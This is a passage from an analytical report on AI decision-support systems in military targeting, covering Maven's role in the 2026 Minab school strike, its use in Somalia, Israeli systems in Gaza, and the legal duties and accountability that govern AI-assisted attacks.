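Most later evidence has been testimony. The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* mentions an internal Israeli intelligence database indicating that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. Even if that figure is right, it can't show whether officers checked the names properly, because the civilian share would also be about 83% if every name were correct and five civilians were killed with each militant.

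RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without full access to the army's systems. Investigators with that access would need:

- the minimum score in force on each date, who set it and how many people it listed;
- the times at which each reviewer opened and approved a name, and which evidence they looked at;
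- the number of names that analysts, intelligence officers and commanders refused;
- the accuracy check, including its sample size, its threshold and its definition of a militant;
- the expected and actual deaths from each strike, and who the dead were.

The refusals would be especially informative. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong and reviewers refused only 370 people, they caught at most a tenth of the errors, however long they spent. If they refused several thousand after opening intercepted calls or recent video, the military's account would look much stronger. Investigators should also compare units, because an average review time of about ten minutes could mean that one unit took 20 minutes and another took 20 seconds.

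Some of these records may not exist. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards.

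## The Maven system and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces had prepared that day's strikes with the help of the Maven Smart System, and critics soon blamed the software. American records had listed the building as a military site for years, although at least one American analyst had worked out by about 2019 that it was a school. The argument over Gaza, by contrast, is mainly about how carefully officers checked names that a program had just produced.

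### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and that the software company Palantir replaced it. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Palantir's system now merges radar signals, drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposes targets and ways to attack them. From late 2024 the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic can no longer supply the US military.

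People still make decisions at every step. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how American forces handle targets they choose well in advance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains the commander's role.

| Step | What software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Merges images, signals and reports into one map | Intelligence staff maintain the underlying records |
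| Propose targets | Lists possible targets by type and ranks them by importance | Central Command keeps the target list, and military lawyers scrutinise it |
| Check targets | Can compare old and new satellite images, if someone asks | Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours |
| Plan the attack | Suggests a unit, a direction of attack, weapons and fuel | A commander chooses a plan and decides whether to strike |
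| Assess damage | Goes through damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes | Commanders decide what to strike next |

There is also an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" and now need only one. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a similar estimate from September. Merging the systems saves time, but it may also remove a useful source of doubt. A commander with eight systems might notice that two of them label a building differently, while a merged map may show only one label.

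An often repeated comparison is that about 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that once took some 2,000. This measures output and doesn't show how many mistakes the smaller staff would catch. If 2,000 people each spent eight hours on a list of 1,000 targets, each target would get 16 hours of staff time. With 20 people, it would get less than ten minutes.

Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions such as poor weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the military already had the building's coordinates but was wrong about its use.

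### Maven in the Iran war

In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in its first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after one month. The White House gave a similar total for the first 38 days. That averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's count.

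It is less clear how many of these targets Maven proposed. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti's sources said that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that people had compiled the list of fixed sites in Iran over decades. A building from that list and a missile launcher the software detected that morning would both count as targets struck with Maven's help.

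Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, said AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

### How the school stayed on the target list

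The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration.

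Satellites were not the only way to find out. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, describes a database called MIDB that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

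The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images behind the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the playground markings had been visible for at least a year. The age of the images would then only partly explain the strike, because someone who looked at them carefully might have recognised a school.

The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites as a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre in 2024, said it was well known that the list was out of date, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sharply reduced the centre's size, and its work on updating the lists stopped as a result.

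In the last days of February 2026, the military received an order for an extensive assault. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars, and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is not publicly known whether it carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

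The platform staff used to develop targets also displayed warnings. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Whoever approved the strike has not been publicly named. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. He is very likely right, since American doctrine gives that decision to a commander. But that would be consistent with every account of what went wrong, including the one that blames the software.

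### The strike and the dead

The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He told a neighbour, whose account the Associated Press published, that he heard the explosions ten minutes after he left.

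Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school. It reports that three missiles hit the compound, while Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors civilian harm, reports that at least two hit the school and the pharmacy next to it. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring base. That pattern makes a stray missile unlikely. In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the preliminary inquiry said Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

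Casualty figures differ:

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | 168 | At least 110 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN mission, according to EconoTimes | 157 | No separate figure |
| Klare | More than 170 | Most |

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, which makes that the best minimum for the death toll. They included 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. The Iranian figures came from a government that restricted reporters, shut down the internet and used the dead as propaganda. As Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces them, they also contain an error, because the 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120 children, not 110. Even so, the official total is only 11 higher than Airwars's count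 of named victims.

President Trump first blamed Iran and said as late as the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible. The American military has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but has not formally admitted killing the children.

### Stale data, software or staff cuts

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti in March that human analysts were to blame, because they had either missed the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare thousands of images and search public records. Officials told The New York Times that month that human error, not new technology, was the likely cause.

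In September, Bloomberg also attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, citing officials involved in the inquiry. It reported that two other causes were staff relying too much on AI under time pressure and the Pentagon having cut most of the people whose job was to protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do, because Maven could have recommended the site based on an old human-made list that described it as a naval facility. Both sets of sources are anonymous. People close to the military's AI programmes may want to defend the technology, while officials under investigation may prefer to blame a supplier or the defense secretary. The later account deserves more weight because its sources had access to the inquiry's evidence.

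One way to compare the causes is to imagine each one removed. If the database had been correct, the school would probably have survived. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken it off the list.

Removing Maven would not have corrected the database. TRT World compares the strike to the Belgrade embassy bombing, which involved no AI. Without Maven, however, staff might not have been able to prepare 1,000 strikes for one day. They might have reached Minab later, after a slower review, or put a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz at the top of a shorter list.

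The effect of the staff cuts is the hardest to judge. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that civilian-protection teams help compile no-strike lists, point out where many civilians live and suggest smaller weapons. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site. Raw Story's *Hegseth 'set the stage' for killing 123 kids* (2026) reports that officials in the inquiry said the cuts helped "set the stage" for the strike. ProPublica reported that Central Command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, though it is unclear whether the new staff arrived in time.

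The wrong entry had also gone uncorrected before the cuts, when the civilian-protection centre still had its staff, which weakens the claim that a full team would have found it. But keeping a worldwide list up to date is a different job from reviewing the targets for next week's attack, and ten people were more likely than one to notice a playground.

### What staff trusted Maven to do

Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. This account is more specific than the phrase "overreliance on AI," which suggests that an officer believed a recommendation because it came from a computer.

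Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company is right about what Maven was supposed to do, staff were relying on a check that did not exist. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, they trusted the software to fulfil a contract that nobody had set for it. Staff needed a plain list of the checks that Maven did not perform, because publishing its accuracy at recognising vehicles would not have corrected their belief.

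Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. Staff could hardly have been waiting for a warning about old intelligence if the platform had already shown one repeatedly. Perhaps the warnings were in a different program, or senior officials saw them while the people reviewing targets did not. The warnings might also have been general reminders that did not mention Minab. If nobody reviewing the site saw a warning, the reviewers made an error of omission, but if somebody saw one and dismissed it, the software worked and a person overrode it.

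### Who had the information and the power

The public evidence suggests that the people with the most information about the school had the least power over the strike.

| Who | What they apparently knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The building had become a school | Record it in a tool that did not feed the target database |
| Staff who maintained the database | The building was a military site, according to the old entry | Correct the entry |
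| Officials who saw the warnings | The intelligence was old | Order a new check or postpone the strike |
| The civilian-protection official | Nothing about this target, since nobody in that role reviewed it | Advise against the strike |
| The commander who approved the strike | Probably that it was part of a naval base | Refuse |

No one in the table clearly both knew the building was a school and had the power to spare it. The officials whom CNN's sources described came closest. They had the power to order another look, and a warning that the intelligence was years out of date was reason enough to do so, even if they did not know about the school.

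How unreasonable it was to ignore the warnings depends on how many there were. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets had one, and a new check took half an hour. Ten analysts could have checked them all in five hours. If 900 targets had a warning, the same analysts would have needed 45 hours each, and most of them would have learned to click past the warnings. That many warnings is quite possible, since The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old. It would make the officials' behaviour easier to understand, but it would also mean the command started a campaign knowing that most of its intelligence was old.

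A different default could have prevented the strike even if everyone was too busy to read the warning. The software could have kept every fixed target, including the school, off the list until a person confirmed it with a recent image. An overworked staff would then have struck fewer targets on the first day.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs in 2017. Both points seem right, since the command had a duty to check its intelligence and the armed forces had for years neglected the profession that does the checking.

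### Congress and Central Command respond

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that targeting may outpace people's ability to confirm what the software gives them. The Minab strike supports their point about approval, because a commander's signature did not reveal the school. It is weaker support for blaming speed alone, because staff had failed to correct the entry for about seven years without any time pressure.

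Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has also added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies "that human review missed". Some staff had thought they already had a similar check.

More AI is a sensible response to this particular mistake. A program could compare each target with recent satellite images and public maps, and flag any that seem to have changed for a person to review. But it has to use sources independent of the target database, or its check will be as circular as the one before the Belgrade bombing.

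It also needs people to investigate what it flags. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the program flags eight of those plus 5% of the other 990. Staff would have to investigate about 58 flags, about 50 of them false alarms. At an hour each, a lone civilian-protection official would need more than seven working days. The two outdated targets that the program missed would go forward with a note that AI had verified them, which might make reviewers less careful.

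Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported in July that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may help the remaining staff read faster, but it cannot call off a strike and has no standing to object if a general wants to go ahead.

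### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to answer that question for Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with its records for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

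| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the pre-Maven rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes can therefore explain roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death toll per strike can explain the other 19.

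The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If strikes are independent, chance could easily account for a difference of that size. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike can kill a dozen people.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a requirement for near certainty before a strike. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and a higher share that harm civilians, the same pattern critics attribute to Maven. Maven could still have contributed by finding more targets for commanders to attack under the new rules, but comparing strikes before and after it arrived cannot separate its effect from that of the rule change.

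Shabibi acknowledges that other factors played a part, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He claims only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it does. The figures support that claim, but they are too few to rule out a modest benefit that the looser rules concealed.

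The declaration covered only part of the country, so researchers could run a better test by comparing strikes inside and outside that area. If Maven was in use in both places but the rules changed only inside the area, a rise in the share of harmful strikes outside it would be some evidence against Maven, though there may have been too few strikes there to tell. A list of the strikes that used Maven would be far better, because researchers could then compare strikes with and without it under the same rules.

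Individual cases can show how Maven contributes to a particular death, even when statistics can't. In 2019, American special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

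Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander decided that it was a threat. Without Maven, he might never have known the vehicle was there, and the three men might have driven home. An accuracy score would count this detection as a success.

The Pentagon can disclose such information when it wants to. Airwars notes that after earlier strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

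### What the inquiry could settle

In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Minab inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the military had also delayed its standard intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months but would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report had still not appeared in early December. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

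The full report could answer several questions that anonymous officials have left open:

- whether Maven proposed the school building itself, or only displayed an entry from the old list;
- which program produced the warnings about old intelligence, who saw them and who decided to go ahead;
- whether anyone carried out the optional vetting or asked for a comparison of satellite images;
- how long reviewers spent on the site, and the date of the newest image they saw;
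- why the analyst's note in 2019 did not lead anyone to correct the database.

Answering the first two questions would do the most to settle the disagreement between Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's. If Maven only displayed the old entry and an official dismissed a clear warning about it, the March account would be close to the truth. If Maven moved the site up the list and reviewers saw no warning, the software played a larger part in the decision than its defenders have admitted.

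Even a complete report on the school strike would cover only one of more than 13,000 targets. To learn how common such mistakes were, investigators would have to check a random sample of the others against recent images. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, which could still mean as many as about 130 wrong targets.

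## What the law requires and who answers for a wrong strike

An officer who bombs a school, honestly believing it is a barracks, has not necessarily committed a crime. Whether she or her country broke the law depends largely on what they did to check what the target was. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States violated the laws of war at Minab even if nobody meant to hit a school, because its forces did not take all feasible precautions.

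Governments disagree about whether the existing laws of war already secure human authority over attacks prepared with AI. Russia says they do, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a new treaty. Most governments at the UN talks in Geneva reply that the old rules were not designed for automated targeting. Amoroso and colleagues think existing law already supports a demand for meaningful human control over decision-support systems, but they also want a treaty because the race for speed is eroding that control.

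The case for a new rule differs between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. For autonomous weapons, states have to settle whether a machine may apply rules that seem to call for human judgement. With decision support, a person still makes the decision, so the existing duties clearly apply to her. But the law doesn't specify how long she must look at a target or what evidence she needs.

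### What someone has to check

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the main duty of people who plan or decide on an attack is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Human Rights Watch points out that the duties to verify and to cancel also apply in Iran as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

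"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. An officer may have only ten seconds to decide about a missile launcher that is about to fire, but she can usually wait for another drone flight before deciding about a two-storey building, which will probably still be there tomorrow.

Under the same treaty, attackers who doubt whether a house or school has a military use must presume that it has none. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers this presumption. If any doubt were enough, even a score of 97% would rule out an attack, as would almost every intelligence report. But the score can't remove the doubt by itself, because the program may be less accurate in this town than in its tests, or may have used old video.

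For the two-storey building, the duty to verify might break down like this:

| What to check | Who is best placed to check it | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program is reliable in this kind of town | Testers, and the commander who decides to use it | Trials before use and after each major update |
| Whether the building is still a headquarters | An analyst with a source the program did not use | Perhaps half an hour for a drone to arrive, then a few minutes of video |
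| Who else is in or near the building | Civilian-protection staff | Recent video, public maps and local records |
| Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | The commander, with a legal adviser | A considered judgement once the other answers are in |
| Whether anything has changed | Whoever can still stop the strike | Watching the building until the bomb is released |

The officer need not do all of this herself, because the duty falls on everyone who plans or decides on the attack. But she should rely on another person's check only if she has good reason to think that person made it, since merely assuming so is not a precaution. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, but Palantir says that this was not its job.

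Suppose a command has 1,000 fixed targets and 20 analysts, and comparing a target with a recent image takes ten minutes. The analysts would finish in a little over eight hours. At 20 seconds per target they would finish in 17 minutes, but would hardly have time to open the image. A commander who chose the faster review would have to explain why the attack could not wait one more shift. Surprise is a legitimate reason, especially on the first day of a war, when launchers may fire and enemy leaders may scatter. It is a weaker reason to rush the review of a building, because the force could still strike it a day later.

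AI can also make more precautions feasible. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that proponents of military AI promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. If a program can search public business listings for schools in a few minutes, a command that has it has less excuse for not running the search. AI could therefore raise the standard of care the law requires of officers, even as it puts them under time pressure.

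Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that the duty of precautions is still being met in practice. They study Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets. In their view, it therefore does more than assist, and can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also say that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight.

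An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers and jurists, defends the Israeli practice. According to the article, the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase. The intelligence is checked in later stages, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack.

The article describes the army's procedures, but several of the soldiers who spoke to reporters described much less thorough ones. Even if every unit followed the army's procedures, confining AI to the early phase would not be very reassuring, because that is when most of the facts enter the file. A lawyer can find a mistake only if she has evidence that contradicts it. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had a file that looked sound, and they approved an attack on an embassy.

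### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on human judgement in the use of weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the original in November 2012. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

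The phrase is deliberately flexible. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander could satisfy the directive by deciding where, when and against what to release an autonomous weapon, without approving each strike. Article 36 would not call this meaningful human control if the weapon then carried out several separate attacks.

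The directive covers weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected but may first point out and rank possible targets. A missile system that does this is covered, but a separate program that combines intelligence and suggests buildings to a headquarters as targets generally is not, because it cannot fire anything.

If the program sends coordinates to an armed drone after a 20-second countdown unless the officer objects, the arrangement probably counts as an autonomous weapon. With some exceptions, senior Pentagon officials must review such weapons before development and again before use. If the officer instead has to press approve, and spends 20 seconds on each building, the directive requires no such review of the program. Yet if she is paying attention, she has the same time and evidence in both cases.

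CSIS would close this gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would cover programs like Maven, but it might also cover maps, radios and old databases. An old database entry put the Minab school on the target list, so including databases may be less excessive than it sounds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead.

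The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. In July, Just Security described it as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether a new version would cover recommendation software.

Congress may also write the phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put it in a draft defense bill in June. The draft would also require systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A law would be harder for a defense secretary to discard than a directive. But "ultimate human responsibility" mostly concerns who answers for an attack, so an officer can bear it for a strike that she had no time to examine.

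### A declaration and a draft

The United States sponsored the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration is not binding and covers military AI in general, including decision support as well as weapons. It calls on states to train people who use or approve the use of such systems to understand their limits, and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it does not call for human control over each attack.

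The Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva has been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 drafts called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, which is stronger language than the declaration's. But their scope is narrower, so even an excellent clause on automation bias would protect people only from mistakes by the operators of autonomous weapons. An officer with a list of recommended buildings would get more help from the declaration, if her government took it seriously.

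Training is also only a partial answer, because an officer may understand automation bias and still have no independent evidence or no time to look at it. Either text would be more useful with a minimum condition for using recommendations, such as a recent image from a separate source for every fixed target.

### The November conference in Geneva

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its members met for a week in November 2026 to review the convention. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted an agreement in 2026.

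The seven countries did not get their negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. States have put off that decision until the draft is finished.

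Supporters of a treaty think existing law does not deal adequately with machines that choose their own targets, and they want to act before such weapons become too common to regulate easily. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

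Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and in an earlier paper it asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the technology, but that motive does not refute their arguments. Opponents of a treaty can also point out that inspectors would struggle to verify a rule about human control, since a software update might remove the control overnight. A country that obeyed the treaty could face an enemy that only claimed to obey it.

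These are better reasons to write a treaty carefully than to have none. The existing duty to take feasible precautions is at least as hard to verify, and nobody proposes abolishing it. A treaty could start with rules that can be checked against evidence, such as limits on target types and mission length, or a duty to keep records of each attack. Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but states that agree on this can still disagree about whether a commander may leave a machine to search a district for a month. A treaty could answer questions like that.

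The convention works by consensus, which favours opponents of an agreement. If each of the 128 members had even a 1% chance of objecting, and they decided independently, an agreement would pass only about 28% of the time. States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel mines, but the major military powers might stay out. Amoroso and colleagues also note that some countries have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty.

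A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered Lavender, the Gospel or the use of Maven at Minab, because a person had to approve the strikes. Amoroso and colleagues therefore propose a treaty on military AI that goes beyond autonomous weapons. If such a treaty proves impossible, they want armies to put the requirements for meaningful human control in their doctrine and legal manuals. Dorsey and Bo also urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

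The second option seems more promising in the short term. A single army could require fresh images, independent sources and a minimum review time without waiting for 127 other countries. But the same army can drop these requirements when it is in a hurry. The Pentagon, for example, cut its civilian-protection staff without breaking any treaty.

### Operator and commander

Suppose the officer approves a strike on the two-storey building, which the machine scored at 97%, and it turns out to be a clinic. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor would need to prove more than a mistake. Human Rights Watch says serious violations are war crimes when people commit them deliberately or recklessly. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove than recklessness. An officer who believed the screen would probably meet neither standard, but one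 who saw stretchers on the video and approved the strike anyway might meet both.

Following the program may have seemed safer for her career, but she may still become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of an automated system she had little control over. If the strike becomes a scandal, investigators will find her name in the log, and she, unlike the program, can lose her career over it.

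A fair investigation would examine what the officer could have known and done in the time she had. If she had 20 seconds and no evidence except the program's, whoever imposed those conditions is more responsible than she is. She may still be partly responsible, since she knew how little she had checked and could have reported it or refused to sign. But punishing only her would leave the next officer working under the same conditions.

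Her commander might be responsible for ordering an unlawful attack. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes when they knew or should have known about them. It applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, but an honest mistake by the officer is usually not a crime, and a program cannot commit one. The doctrine therefore might not apply to a commander who designs a process in which dozens of well-meaning people make mistakes.

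Amoroso and colleagues offer another way to hold people responsible. They argue that if Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, as +972 Magazine reported, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. In their view, this breached the rules on distinction and proportionality, and individuals could face charges where the conduct amounted to a war crime.

Virtual certainty of hitting a wrong target at some point in a whole campaign seems too broad a test. With a 10% error rate, the chance that 50 strikes include at least one wrong target is about 99.5%. With a 1% error rate, the chance across 500 strikes is still above 99%. Under this test, any large bombing campaign would break the law, however careful the army was.

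Amoroso and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that the reported practice violated the duty of precautions. If a commander knows about a 10% error rate and decides against an easy check that would reduce it, the commander has failed to do everything feasible. This argument depends on how burdensome the check would have been, so it does not apply to a careful army that still makes mistakes. A breach of the law is easier to establish this way than a crime, because a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew and intended.

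### State and supplier

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. Human Rights Watch says a state that violates the laws of war must also make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate and prosecute war crimes by its own forces. State responsibility closes part of the "responsibility gap". The families at Minab can say that the United States owes them something without knowing which analyst misread which image.

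They do need a violation. A state that took every feasible precaution and still hit a school might have made a tragic but lawful mistake. Human Rights Watch thinks this defence fails for Minab, and wrote in March that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". It relied on press reports of the military's preliminary findings that officers had used outdated data. The case has become stronger since then, because CNN's sources said officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence.

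Those warnings also bear on individual responsibility. Human Rights Watch wants investigators to ask what the people involved knew or should have known about the school. An official who dismissed a specific warning about that building would be much closer to recklessness than one who dismissed a general reminder after seeing hundreds of others that day. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may show which of these happened, but a state that investigates itself can delay both disclosure and compensation.

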